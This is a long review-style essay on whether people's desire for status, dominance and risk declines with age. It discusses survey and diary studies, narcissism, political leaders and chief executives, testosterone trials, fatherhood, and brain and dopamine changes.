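Neuroscience News' *15 Key Motives Drive Human Behavior* describes a study of 15 human motives in which younger people put more weight on status and play, while older people put more weight on comfort and fear. *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?*, a review of earlier research, concluded that status matters to people of different ages, genders and cultures. These findings are compatible, because a motive can weaken with age without disappearing.

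The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asks people how important various values are to them, including power (wealth and authority) and achievement (success and admiration). His *Basic Human Values* (2006) reported that, across 20 European countries, age correlated at roughly −0.25 with achievement but only about −0.1 with power. These comparisons are also cross-sectional.

Schwartz's scores measure relative priorities, because he compares each value with the average importance a person gives to all the values. If someone comes to care more about security, their score for power will fall even if they want power as much as before. His results are therefore weak evidence that the wish for power itself declines. They do suggest that older people give less priority to being admired for success, which is evidence against the idea that people simply exchange dominance for prestige as they age.

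### Ambition at work

A wish for promotion should be easiest to detect among people who could still be promoted. In El Khawli and colleagues' diary study, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they had tried that day "to get ahead of my co-workers", along with two similar goals. The average rating was only 2.20. About 71 per cent of the variation came from lasting differences between people, so workers who wanted to get ahead on one day mostly wanted to on other days too.

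Older workers did not have significantly weaker status motives overall (the correlation with age was −0.09). The study found a decline only through weaker growth orientation, which was 0.17 points lower for each decade of age. Each additional point of growth orientation was associated with 0.28 points more status motive, which implies a fall in status motive of about 0.05 points a decade, or 0.2 points between the ages of 25 and 65.

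The effect is small, but the diary study may have missed some of the decline because it included only people working at least 30 hours a week. People who lose interest in their careers can retire early or cut their hours, so the 60-year-olds who remained in the sample may be more ambitious than most people their age.

Larger reviews of workplace research did find a decline. *Age and work-related motives*, a meta-analysis cited by El Khawli and colleagues, found that older workers were less motivated by competition, power and status. In a study of 747 employees, Heidemeier found that achievement goals mattered less to older workers, but they were more attached to their employers and enjoyed the work itself more, which made up for the difference.

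### Confidence and entitlement

Narcissism combines several traits, some of them close to dominance. In *Development of Narcissism Across the Life Span* (2024), Orth, Krauss and Back combined longitudinal studies of 37,247 people and distinguished three forms. Agentic narcissism includes feelings of superiority and a need for admiration. Antagonistic narcissism includes arrogance, entitlement and a readiness to exploit others. People with neurotic narcissism are insecure and easily hurt by criticism.

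Agentic narcissism fell by 0.28 standard deviations between the ages of 8 and 77, antagonistic narcissism by 0.41 and neurotic narcissism by 0.55. Because the studies followed the same people over time, differences between generations can't explain the decline, which makes this some of the better evidence that people become less domineering with age. But the changes were slow: spread evenly over those 69 years, the fall in antagonistic narcissism would be about 0.06 standard deviations a decade.

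People also ranked about the same relative to others over time. Over an average of about 11 years, the correlation between a person's earlier and later agentic narcissism was 0.73, after correction for measurement error. A man whose sense of superiority is much stronger than his classmates' at 30 will probably still have a stronger one than most of them at 41, even if they have all become slightly more modest.

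By contrast, assertiveness increases with age, especially between 20 and 40, in the meta-analysis by Roberts and colleagues. This increase is weak evidence of growing ambition, because people can become more assertive without a stronger desire for rank. A new manager, for example, has to chair meetings and refuse requests, and may become more confident with practice.

### Respect and legacy

Dominance-seeking could decline with age while the wish for prestige lasts, because the two carry different risks. Threats can provoke retaliation, and a person with a family and a career has more to lose from it. Respect depends more on knowledge and skill, which people can keep building for decades. An experienced surgeon can gain standing by teaching a difficult operation, which gives others little reason to retaliate.

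Legacy also depends less on how much time a person has left. Working hard for a year to win a promotion might be worthwhile for someone with 20 years left to work, but hardly for someone who will retire in two. If the older worker trains a successor instead, the result can last long after retirement and death.

Some evidence suggests that older people care more about helping and teaching. El Khawli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a positive relationship between age and generativity, the wish to coach others and pass on what one knows. *Age and work-related motives* also found that older workers had a stronger motive to help others.

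El Khawli and colleagues expected older workers to strive less for status partly because competing with colleagues would make it harder to coach them. But coaching can also be a way of gaining prestige. A 62-year-old engineer may honestly deny that he is trying to get ahead of his co-workers while hoping that they will name the design method he taught them after him. He would score low on status striving and high on generativity. Measures of generativity don't clearly distinguish him from an engineer who teaches just as much because she likes her younger colleagues and doesn't care who remembers her.

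The evidence that people replace the wish for dominance with a wish for prestige as they age is therefore mixed. Antagonistic narcissism falls somewhat more than agentic narcissism, which fits this idea, but in Schwartz's surveys the value that includes admiration declines more than power does. A direct test would measure the two wishes separately in the same people over decades. Tackett and colleagues' questionnaire separates them, but their participants were 13 to 23 years old.

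Old people may also want respect but get less of it. *Subjective social status across the past, present, and future* reports that people attribute the highest status to the middle-aged and less to the young and the old. The imaginary man at 70 may enjoy calls from former colleagues because they are his only remaining source of status, so judging his ambition by his position would underestimate it.

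### Political leaders

Most people lose formal power when they retire, but some heads of government keep it into their seventies or eighties. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) examines whether older leaders are less aggressive by linking leaders' ages to more than a century of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

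In general, older leaders were more likely to start such disputes and escalate them, the reverse of the age pattern for assault in most Western countries. The relationship depended on the type of government, though, and did not hold in personalist regimes, where a single ruler faces few checks.

That exception matters because rulers with few checks have the most freedom to act on their own inclinations. If ageing itself made leaders more belligerent, the effect should be clearest among them. In other regimes, parties, ministers and voters help decide who leads and whether to use force, so part of the link between age and disputes may come from the circumstances in which those regimes have older leaders.

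Starting a dispute is also a rough measure of a leader's wish for dominance. A 70-year-old prime minister may threaten a neighbouring country because he enjoys power, because his generals have persuaded him that his own country is in danger, or because he expects to lose the next election.

### Chief executives

Chief executives also decide on behalf of an organisation, and researchers can compare many more of them. Yim (2013), in *The Acquisitiveness of Youth*, studied how often American companies announced acquisitions. A company whose chief executive was 20 years older was about 30 per cent less likely to announce one.

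Yim attributes this age difference to pay, though it looks like declining ambition. Chief executives tend to get a large, permanent pay rise after an acquisition. A 45-year-old can collect it for 20 years and a 63-year-old for perhaps two, so the younger one gains more from the same deal. The evidence supports this explanation, because the age difference was strongest in companies where chief executives could expect the largest rises. A general decline in the wish to expand would not by itself produce that pattern.

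Serfling (2014), in *CEO Age and the Riskiness of Corporate Policies*, found that companies with older chief executives had less volatile share prices, spent less on research and development, and diversified more when they bought other firms. This difference may partly reflect which companies hire older chief executives. A start-up that depends on one unproven product may look for a 40-year-old, while an established food company may prefer someone of 60. Company risk would then be lower under older chief executives even if nobody became more cautious with age.

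Following the same executive in the same company would be better, but it would not fully solve the problem, because companies also age and their best opportunities may come early. Even a result free of this problem would concern corporate risk more than dominance, since a chief executive can avoid acquisitions and still intimidate the staff.

### Why people in power may not mellow

One possible reason older leaders are not more peaceful is that people who lose their ambition are more likely to leave office. This selection can raise the average ambition of those who remain even while each person's ambition declines.

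Suppose 100 leaders take office at age 50. Half are ambitious and have a 10 per cent chance of starting a dispute each year, and half are moderate and have a 2 per cent chance. The average is 6 per cent. By age 70, each leader's chance has fallen by a fifth, to 8 per cent for the ambitious and 1.6 per cent for the moderate. If 20 ambitious leaders and 2 moderate ones are still in office, the average is about 7.4 per cent. A researcher who compared leaders aged 50 and 70 would conclude that age makes leaders more aggressive, even though each leader had become less aggressive.

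The stability of narcissism makes this selection effect more plausible. Relative differences in ambition last for years, so people whose unusual ambition drew them to office can remain unusually ambitious while they hold it. Selection is probably weaker where leaders have to leave after a fixed term, so comparing countries with and without term limits would help test this explanation.

Holding office also removes many of the physical risks of aggression. A president who would probably lose a bar fight at 75 can still order an air strike. This could explain why leaders' aggression does not fall as their bodies weaken, but not why it would rise. It also can't be enough by itself to keep people aggressive, because chief executives make fewer acquisitions as they get older, even though buying a company takes no physical strength.

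Age could also act directly, by changing how leaders see the time they have left. An old ruler might avoid a war whose benefits he won't live to see, or start one because it is his last chance to win back a lost province.

Comparing political leaders with chief executives supports an explanation based on incentives. Both groups competed fiercely for their positions, and neither needs physical strength to do the job. Yet older chief executives make fewer bold moves, while older political leaders in general start more disputes. An executive's rewards from a deal mostly end at retirement, but a head of government may have no planned retirement, and their place in history does not depend on how long they live to enjoy it. This is only a possible explanation, because no study has compared the two groups directly and buying a company is very different from threatening a country.

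Researchers could deal with selection by comparing the same leader at different ages, such as 55 and 65, since other leaders leaving office cannot explain a change in one person. But the leader at 65 also has ten more years of experience, and perhaps more enemies. Researchers could also study close elections between a younger and an older candidate. When a few votes decide the winner, the countries that elect the older candidate should otherwise resemble those that elect the younger one.

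### Whether people get enough

People sometimes explain the calm of old age as satiation, meaning that older people want less rank because they have had enough of it. If satiation, rather than age itself, weakens the wish for rank, people with more rank should want less of it than others of the same age. The wish should also be weak in middle age, when people's standing is usually highest, and grow again if they lose that standing.

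Most of the evidence is against a steady decline in the wish for power with age. In the American surveys, men's hope for power was strongest in middle age. In Jenkins's study, women who had many chances to influence others came to want power more, and those who had few came to want it less. Someone who stops seeking promotion at 63 may simply have too little time left to benefit from it.

But studies of people in power can't rule out satiation, because a minister who has had enough can resign and disappear from the data. Some people probably do become content with what they have achieved. Better evidence would come from comparing employees who narrowly won a promotion with those who narrowly missed it, then asking both groups ten years later how much they still wanted to rise. If rank satisfies people, the winners should want to rise less than those who missed out, even though both groups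 have aged equally.

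## Testosterone and other hormones

A common explanation for why men take fewer risks and compete less for rank as they age is that they lose testosterone, the main male sex hormone. This can account for much of the change only if testosterone strongly affects these behaviours and falls far enough at the ages when they decline.

Animal experiments made a link between testosterone and aggression plausible. *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2020) describes a nineteenth-century experiment in which Berthold removed the testes of young male chickens. The birds did not develop normal aggression unless they then received a testis from another chicken. Young men are unusually violent and high in testosterone, but they also differ from older men in many other ways.

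### How much testosterone men lose

*A Validated Age-Related Normative Model for Male Total Testosterone* (Kelsey, Li and colleagues, 2014) combined about 10,000 measurements from 13 studies of healthy males aged 3 to 101. Average testosterone peaked at 15.4 nanomoles per litre at age 19, fell 16 per cent to 13.0 by age 40, and then stayed level. Testosterone varies far more than this among men of the same age. At 19, the middle 95 per cent ranged from 7.2 to 31.1.

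The timing of testosterone's decline also doesn't match the fall in offending. The classic age-crime curve falls steeply in the twenties, but average testosterone at 30 is only 12 per cent below its peak. It is also higher at 30 (13.6) than at 15 (10.3), although on the classic curve 15-year-olds offend much more than 30-year-olds. Self-rated willingness to take risks, by contrast, kept falling until about 65 in the German and Dutch panels, well after the age at which Kelsey and colleagues found that average testosterone stopped falling.

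A larger analysis that used a more accurate laboratory method found even less change. *Factors associated with circulating sex hormones in men* (Marriott, Murray and colleagues, 2023) pooled data on 21,074 men and found that testosterone differed negligibly between the ages of 17 and 70, then clearly declined.

These figures are for total testosterone and may understate the loss. Proteins in the blood bind nearly all of the hormone, leaving 0.5 to 3 per cent free. Hauger, Saelzler and colleagues (2022) report in *The role of testosterone, the androgen receptor, and hypothalamic-pituitary–gonadal axis in depression* that free testosterone falls faster, by 1.5 to 2 per cent a year in older men, because one of these proteins becomes more plentiful with age. If behaviour depends on free testosterone, hormones could explain more of the change in behaviour with age, though the decline is still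 gradual.

Testosterone falls more with age in some populations than in others. *Testosterone is positively associated with coronary artery calcium* reports that Tsimane men, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, have about 37 per cent less testosterone than American men of the same age and lose relatively little of it as they get older. They would be a good test of the hormonal explanation, which predicts that their appetite for risk hardly declines with age.

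### Why following the same men gives a steeper fall

Studies that compare men of different ages typically find that testosterone is 0.3 to 1.0 per cent lower for each year of age, while studies that follow the same men find falls of 1.5 to 2.6 per cent a year, according to *The Global Decline in Sperm Count and Testosterone Levels*. Over 40 years, a fall of 0.5 per cent a year compounds to 18 per cent, and a fall of 2 per cent a year to 55 per cent.

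Mazur, Westerman and Mueller (2013), in *Is Rising Obesity Causing a Secular (Age-Independent) Decline in Testosterone*, found a much larger decline when they followed the same men over time than when they compared men of different ages. They used six examinations of 991 American Air Force veterans between 1982 and 2002. As the men's average age rose from 43 to 63, their average testosterone fell by 207 nanograms per decilitre, from 638 to 431 (about 22 to 15 in the units above). In any one examination, men 20 years apart in age differed by about 100 or less.

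Testosterone appears to fall faster with age when researchers follow the same men over time than when they compare men of different ages. Either a cohort effect or a period effect could produce this gap. If each generation has less testosterone than the one before, comparing men of different ages understates the effect of ageing, because the older men started with more. If something lowered testosterone in men of all ages between 1982 and 2002, following the same men over those years exaggerates the effect of ageing.

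Mazur and colleagues tried to separate the effect of ageing from a decline independent of ageing, using a statistical model that also accounted for weight and marriage. In the model, testosterone was 3.9 nanograms per decilitre lower for each earlier year of birth and fell by 8.9 with each calendar year. They interpreted the 3.9 as the effect of ageing and the 8.9 as the independent decline. But men born in the same year also get a year older every calendar year, so the 8.9 includes ageing. For men of the same age, the model gives a decline of 8.9 minus 3.9, or 5.0, per calendar year, which is about 100 over 20 years. This agrees with the raw data for men in their fifties who were not heavily overweight, whose average was slightly over 100 lower in 2002 than in 1982.

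Changes in laboratory methods, which Mazur and colleagues suspected in two of the six examinations, could account for some of this, but probably not all of it. *Temporal trends in serum testosterone and luteinizing hormone levels* (Santi, Spaggiari and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,256 papers covering more than a million healthy men and found that testosterone had declined over the years even after adjusting for age, body mass and the type of test. *Secular trends in testosterone* (Chodick, Epstein and Shalev, 2020) found a similar decline among 102,334 Israeli men tested between 2006 and 2019.

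If testosterone strongly affected offending, a decline in the hormone at every age should have reduced crime at every age. Teenagers commit less crime than they used to, but midlife arrests in the United States rose over much of the same period.

Illness and weight gain also account for some of the fall in testosterone that looks like ageing. *Late-Onset Hypogonadism as Primary Testicular Failure* gives newer estimates of the fall as about 0.5 per cent a year, and reports that South Australian men without chronic illness lost 0.27 per cent a year, which was indistinguishable from no change. Weight gain can't explain the whole fall, because veterans who gained almost no weight or lost some still had 19 per cent less testosterone after 20 years.

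### Giving men testosterone

*A Bayesian Modeling Approach to Examine the Role of Testosterone Administration* cites a meta-analysis by Kurath and Mata that found a small positive correlation between people's natural testosterone levels and risk-taking. Results vary across individual studies. One found the correlation in men but not women, another in women but not men, and a third found that people with low or high levels were less averse to risk than those in between.

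Even a consistent correlation would not show that testosterone causes risk-taking, so experimenters began giving people the hormone. Their early results conflicted too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Testosterone made men's offers less generous in one experiment and women's offers more generous in another. The experiments that reported significant effects had between 24 and 118 participants, and many had no analysis plan registered in advance. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive if testosterone does nothing, so we would expect scattered positive findings even without a real effect.

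Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, ran a much larger trial. They randomly gave 1,000 Canadian men aged 18 to 45 either a testosterone or a placebo nasal gel, and neither the men nor the experimenters knew which. This dose raises blood testosterone by 60 to 80 per cent, more than the 48 per cent rise that would have returned Mazur and colleagues' veterans to their level of 20 years earlier.

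Half an hour later, the men played games for real money. The researchers had registered nine main predictions, mostly based on earlier positive findings. The table shows six of the outcomes.

| Behaviour | Predicted effect of testosterone | Testosterone group minus placebo group (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing to be paid by tournament instead of a fixed rate | More often | 1.9 percentage points (−4.1 to 7.9) |
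| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of $10 | Higher | $0.06 (−0.09 to 0.19) |
| Share of unfair offers rejected | Higher | 1.5 percentage points (−2.6 to 5.6) |
| Money entrusted to another player, out of $10 | Lower | $0.08 (−0.24 to 0.39) |
| Share of entrusted money returned | Higher | 0.4 percentage points (−1.5 to 2.2) |
| Gift to another player, out of $10 | Lower | −$0.04 (−0.30 to 0.22) |

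The other three outcomes were risk aversion, loss aversion, and how much the cost of giving to charity deterred men. The last tested status-seeking, on the theory that an expensive gift brings the giver more admiration. Testosterone had no detectable effect on any of the nine task-based outcomes, or on men's ratings, from 0 to 10, of their own willingness to take financial risks.

The trial was large enough for Dreber and colleagues to find strong evidence against effects in the predicted direction larger than about 0.15 to 0.26 standard deviations, depending on the outcome. The limit was highest for risk aversion because the estimate leaned slightly towards more risk-taking, as predicted, so a small effect remains possible.

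Some effects of testosterone may take more than half an hour to appear. *Does a single dose of testosterone increase willingness to compete* (Nadler, Wibral and colleagues, 2024) reports two placebo-controlled trials in men, designed independently by researchers in Europe and the United States. The trials had 91 and 242 participants, who did the tasks either 4 hours or 21 to 24 hours after the dose. Neither found a clear effect on willingness to compete, confidence or risk-taking. Both were smaller than the Canadian trial, but they make a sizeable delayed effect less likely.

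One positive result bears more directly on rank. In *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods*, Nave, Nadler and colleagues (2018) found that men given testosterone were more drawn to products associated with status. Perhaps the hormone affects the wish to look important without affecting bets or generosity. But the Canadian trial failed to reproduce many earlier findings, so this one needs a large replication before we can conclude much from it.

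### Aggression

Economic games measure dominance only indirectly. Aggression is closer to dominance, and in a meta-analysis Geniole and colleagues found a correlation of 0.071 between men's usual testosterone level and their aggression. The correlation was stronger in studies that included criminal offenders. In women it was 0.002.

Short-term rises in testosterone correlated somewhat more strongly with men's aggression, at 0.162, although missing studies may have inflated this figure. The correlation is hard to interpret because competition itself can raise testosterone. Feeling challenged may raise both a man's testosterone and his aggression without the hormone causing the aggression.

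In experiments that administered testosterone, its effect on aggression corresponded to a correlation of 0.046 (confidence interval −0.015 to 0.108), which is compatible with a small effect or none. Some experiments found an effect only in particular men, such as those who were already dominant or impulsive. These findings are plausible, but searching through subgroups also produces false positives. Dreber and colleagues tested whether testosterone made dominant men in particular more willing to compete, and found no sign that it did.

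We can roughly estimate how much the fall in testosterone could reduce aggression. The veterans' loss of 207 nanograms per decilitre was about 1.2 standard deviations. If the correlation of 0.071 were entirely causal, that loss would reduce aggression by about 0.08 standard deviations (1.2 × 0.071). By comparison, antagonistic narcissism falls by 0.41 standard deviations between childhood and old age. Imperfect measurement probably makes the true correlation with testosterone somewhat higher, but even doubling it would give a drop of only 0.17. A language model has no testosterone to lose, but these figures suggest that falling testosterone is only a small part of what calms men down.

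### Puberty, long-term levels and real contests

A single dose in an adult can't reproduce what testosterone does during development. *Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males* distinguishes between organizational effects, which permanently shape the brain during early critical periods, and activational effects, which last only while the hormone is acting. Dreber and colleagues tested only activational effects, and an experiment on organizational effects would be unethical.

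Organizational effects might help explain why boys become bolder in adolescence or why men are more violent than women, but they are less useful for explaining why men calm down with age. If testosterone at 13 changes the brain permanently, a drop in testosterone at 50 should not undo the change.

Another possibility is that testosterone affects behaviour only after months or years. Gideon Nave, who worked on the Canadian trial, told Knowledge at Wharton that long-term experiments with testosterone aren't safe or practical. The longest comparable trial that Dreber and colleagues knew of gave 200 menopausal women testosterone, oestrogen or a placebo for four weeks. It found no effects on a range of economic tasks, but it was too small to detect slight ones.

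Researchers can study the effects of long-term testosterone levels without giving anyone the hormone by comparing people with different genes. People inherit variants that slightly raise or lower their testosterone, and their later behaviour can't change those variants. If testosterone makes men take risks, men with the variants that raise it should take more. Harrison, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Testosterone and socioeconomic position*, used this method with 306,248 British men and women and found little evidence that testosterone affected risk-taking, income or employment.

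This is useful evidence against a large effect but can't exclude a modest one. The variants explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in men's testosterone, and the study measured risk-taking by whether people described themselves as risk-takers. The income estimates show how uncertain the method can be. Men with one standard deviation more testosterone had household incomes £851 a year higher. The genetic estimate of the causal effect was −£31, but its confidence interval ran from −£1,147 to £1,086, which includes £851.

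Laboratory experiments also lack real contests for rank. The men in the Canadian trial sat at isolated computer stations and didn't learn what they had earned until the end, so nobody gained or lost standing in front of the others. Geniole and colleagues note that testosterone seems more closely linked to aggression in people who have been provoked or just lost a competition, both of which threaten their status. They add that there were too few participants to test this properly. A better experiment would give testosterone or a placebo to members of a group that was still working out who was in charge, and record who tried to lead, who threatened others and who gave way.

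### Older men and cancer patients

Doctors give testosterone to some older men, which partly reverses the hormonal changes of ageing. *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly* reports that this treatment didn't increase aggression, as rated by either the men or their partners. In a pilot study of 11 men over 70, injections every three weeks for 12 weeks did not make them more aggressive. In another trial, men with low testosterone became less angry over eight weeks of weekly injections.

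Men given testosterone replacement often feel tired or low before treatment, so feeling better may offset any increase in aggression. The studies also measured aggression, so they may have missed men who became more ambitious but not more hostile. Still, if lost testosterone were the main reason older men are calmer, replacing it should make at least some of them noticeably less calm.

Much larger doses can have that effect. The same review describes a trial in which men aged 20 to 50 with normal testosterone received 600 milligrams a week for six weeks and became more manic and aggressive. Such doses raise testosterone well above normal, whereas ageing moves it within or below the normal range.

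Androgen deprivation therapy, a treatment for advanced prostate cancer, stops the body from making most of its testosterone and can reduce the level in the blood by up to 97 per cent, according to Hauger and colleagues. No man loses that much through normal ageing. If testosterone sustains ambition, these patients should lose interest in rank within months.

Researchers have studied depression in these patients far more than any other psychological outcome. The treatment can also cause severe fatigue, sexual problems and loss of muscle. A patient who stopped competing for promotion might have lost the drive to compete, or he might be exhausted and worried about his cancer. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by comparing patients who receive the therapy with patients at a similar stage of cancer who don't, and asking both groups about dominance, prestige and risk before and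 during treatment.

### Women, oestrogen and cortisol

Women also offend less and rate themselves as less willing to take risks as they get older, and testosterone is an unlikely cause. In Harrison and colleagues' data, 22 per cent of premenopausal women called themselves risk-takers, compared with 16 per cent of postmenopausal women. The two groups had almost the same amount of testosterone available to the body, at 0.37 and 0.36 nanomoles per litre. Their average ages were 14 years apart, so generational differences may have contributed to the gap in risk-taking.

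If men became cautious mainly because they lost testosterone, their self-ratings should fall towards women's. But in the pooled panels, the gap between men's and women's ratings hardly changed with age.

The four-week trial in menopausal women found no effect of oestrogen on their economic choices either, even though women lose much of their oestrogen at menopause, which makes it a more natural candidate than testosterone for explaining a decline in risk-taking. However, *Effects of testosterone enanthate on aggression, risk-taking, competition, mood* cites an experiment in healthy men in which letrozole increased risk-taking, particularly when the odds were unknown. Letrozole blocks the enzyme that turns testosterone into oestrogen, so it raises testosterone and lowers oestrogen, and either change could explain the result. *Risky decision-making in the balloon analogue risk task* found only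 limited evidence that natural sex hormone levels were related to how people played the balloon game.

The evidence linking cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, to risk-taking and dominance is similarly weak. Some researchers have proposed that testosterone promotes these behaviours only in people with low cortisol. Dreber and colleagues found no support for this in their trial, and cortisol by itself was unrelated to risk-taking or willingness to compete. But circumstances can change cortisol levels a great deal. In one study described in *Understanding Risky Behavior*, cortisol in City of London traders rose by 68 per cent over about a week of increasing market volatility.

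### Fatherhood and marriage

Anthropologists in several societies have found that fathers have less testosterone than men without children, according to Scientific American's *Fatherhood, Childcare, and Testosterone*. Men with less testosterone might be more likely to settle down, so Gettler and colleagues tracked 624 young men in the Philippines for four and a half years, starting at about age 21, as PsyPost's *fathers biologically wired to provide offspring care* describes. Their 2011 study concluded that fatherhood itself lowers testosterone.

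Later reviews support a link between fatherhood and lower testosterone but suggest that it is modest and partly temporary. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* reports that meta-analyses found a small to medium association. *Neurobiological Correlates of Fatherhood During the Postpartum Period* found that fathers' testosterone recovers in the months after the birth, and that those who spend more time looking after their children have lower levels.

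Marriage is also associated with lower testosterone. In Mazur and colleagues' study, married veterans had 42 nanograms per decilitre less than unmarried ones, about the same as the difference between men 11 years apart in age. Marriott and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but less than half as large. Where studies attribute all of men's testosterone decline to biological ageing, some of that decline may therefore be an effect of family life.

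The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that fatherhood makes men take fewer risks by lowering their testosterone, though it doesn't rule it out. Testosterone would need to have a strong effect on behaviour, which the trials failed to find. The timing is also a problem. In Washington State, most of the fall in new fathers' arrests came months before the birth, and it lasted, so a dip in testosterone that fades within months can't easily explain it. Their arrests for domestic violence rose at the birth, when lower testosterone should have made them less aggressive.

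## Brain ageing and ageing in other primates

Falling testosterone explains little of the decline in risk-taking and aggression, but the brain changes with age in many other ways. It matures until the mid-twenties, and later in adulthood it slowly loses tissue and some of its dopamine receptors.

Brain scans alone can't separate the effects of biology from those of social life, because people's jobs and families change at the same time as their brains. Studying monkeys and apes helps because they don't retire or get criminal records, and they probably don't know how many years they have left. If their risk-taking and dominance-seeking also decline with age, human institutions can't be the only cause.

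### Reward and self-control up to the mid-twenties

Researchers measure the response to reward by having people win and lose money in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, which rises where brain cells are more active. They look mainly at the nucleus accumbens, a small part of the ventral striatum. They measure self-control with questionnaires or with tasks in which people have to hold back a response, such as one where they press a button for every letter except X.

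Researchers at Leiden University recruited 299 people aged 8 to 25 and scanned most of them twice, two years apart. In the scanner, participants guessed whether a computer would pick heads or tails, and won or lost coins. The difference in accumbens activity between winning and losing was greatest at about 15 to 17. But a large difference could mean that a teenager responds strongly to winning or weakly to losing. Two years is also a small part of the age range, so much of the age pattern comes from comparing different people.

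Other researchers have not always found this peak. *A brief child-friendly reward task reliably activates the ventral striatum* tested two groups aged 7 to 19. In one group, activity did not differ with age. In the other, it was lowest in mid-adolescence, but it rose with age when the researchers excluded participants under 10 and over 18.

Questionnaires about sensation seeking, the wish for new and intense experiences, have given more consistent results. Steinberg and colleagues found that it peaked at around age 19 in data from ten cultures, according to *Parenting, Adolescent Sensation Seeking, and Subsequent Substance Use*. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes a sample of 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Their sensation seeking fell during adulthood, while their impulse control and resistance to peer pressure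 grew. If sensation seeking peaks in youth in most countries, it can't by itself determine when people offend, because the peak age for offending varies so much between countries.

*An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* followed one group of young people from age 11 to 20, and about 1,100 to 1,400 of them answered each time. The table shows their average scores. The delinquency score reflects how many kinds of delinquent act they reported.

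| Age | Sensation seeking (2 to 8) | Self-regulation (2 to 8) | Delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 3.69 | 6.05 | 0.83 |
| 13 | 4.24 | 5.41 | 1.15 |
| 15 | 4.40 | 5.26 | 1.19 |
| 17 | 4.25 | 5.34 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 5.61 | 0.90 |

Sensation seeking and delinquency rose and fell together, as the dual-systems theories predict. But self-regulation got worse between 11 and 15, and at 20 it was still below its level at 11. This is a problem for Steinberg's claim that self-control improves throughout adolescence. He could reply that 11-year-olds rate themselves highly because they have met fewer temptations.

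Averages like these can hide wide variation. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two in five of the 15-year-olds would have scored lower on sensation seeking than the average 20-year-old. The averages also don't show how many people's scores rose. The increase of 0.71 points between ages 11 and 15 could have occurred because everyone's score rose slightly, or because 35 per cent of them rose by two points and the rest did not change. Only the first explanation would justify describing a typical adolescent brain.

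The Leiden researchers found that their participants changed in different ways on the simulated balloon task. They found no such differences in the accumbens response, but individual differences would have been hard to detect because the scans were inconsistent. The agreement between a person's two scans was only 0.33 for the left accumbens and 0.22 for the right, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Two teenagers can also take the same risk for different reasons. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* criticises theories that treat sensation seeking as a failure of control. People who act without thinking tend to have poorer working memory, but sensation seekers do not. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions* adds that adolescents may choose a risk deliberately and put great effort into taking it. A 16-year-old who spends a week planning how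 to get alcohol into a party already has plenty of self-control, so if he stops doing this at 25, better self-control is probably not the reason.

### Dopamine and grey matter in later life

The adult brain loses dopamine receptors as it ages. *Age-associated changes in the hippocampal-ventral striatum-ventral tegmental loop* cites studies that found declines in the two main types, D1 and D2, and in the transporters that carry dopamine back into cells. The losses occur in healthy people as well as in those with Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease. Rabbits and rats also lose D2 receptors, according to *Gi/o-Protein Coupled Receptors in the Aging Brain*, so the loss can't be due to changes specific to human life, such as retirement. Possible causes include the death of brain cells and slower production of new receptors.

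How losing receptors affects people's choices is less clear. Rutledge and colleagues suggested that the loss makes a possible win less attractive. *Altered Value Coding in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Healthy Older Adults* found that older and younger adults' brains responded to risk and reward to a similar degree, but the groups differed in how the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combined the two into an overall value. This fits poorly with the idea that old people gamble less because their brains barely respond to rewards.

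An experiment that changes dopamine would be better evidence than a correlation. When researchers gave aged monkeys a drug that stimulates D2 receptors, the monkeys did better on a memory task. That supports a role for dopamine in the decline of memory, but the experiment did not test risk-taking.

Other researchers have looked for a cause in the brain's structure. In *Neuroanatomy accounts for age-related changes in risk preferences* (2016), Grubb, Tymula and colleagues asked 52 adults aged 18 to 88 to choose repeatedly between a guaranteed $5 and a lottery. Each lottery offered a stated 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of winning between $5 and $120. At the end, the researchers picked one choice at random and paid it out.

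They assumed that people value a chance *p* of winning *v* dollars at *p* × *v*^*α*. When *α* is 1, only the average winnings matter, and a lower *α* means more aversion to risk. Their estimate of *α* fell from 0.61 at age 21 to 0.42 at age 90. At an even chance of winning, the prize must be 5 × 2^(1/*α*) dollars for the lottery to be as attractive as the certain $5. That is about $16 at age 21 and $26 at age 90, compared with $10 for someone who cares only about average winnings.

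Grubb and colleagues also measured the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's cell bodies, in a small part of the right posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. The volume there had predicted young adults' tolerance for risk in earlier work. Older participants had much less grey matter in this region (correlation with age −0.66), and people with less of it took fewer risks.

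### Whether the brain change causes the caution

A brain measure and a behaviour can be correlated simply because both change with age. Grey-haired people, for example, are on average more cautious than dark-haired people because they are older, not because grey hair makes them cautious. Parietal grey matter has a correlation of −0.66 with age. If risk tolerance had a correlation of −0.3 with age, and nothing but age connected it to parietal grey matter, we would still expect a correlation of about 0.2 between them (0.66 × 0.3).

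In the Leiden study, the accumbens response and the number of balloons that participants burst both peaked in mid-adolescence, but the matching peaks are not good evidence that a strong response to reward makes teenagers take risks. Once the researchers took age into account, neither the number of burst balloons nor testosterone helped to predict a person's accumbens response. A questionnaire score for drive, meaning persistence in pursuing goals, did help. The inconsistent scans may have hidden a real link between the accumbens response and the balloon task.

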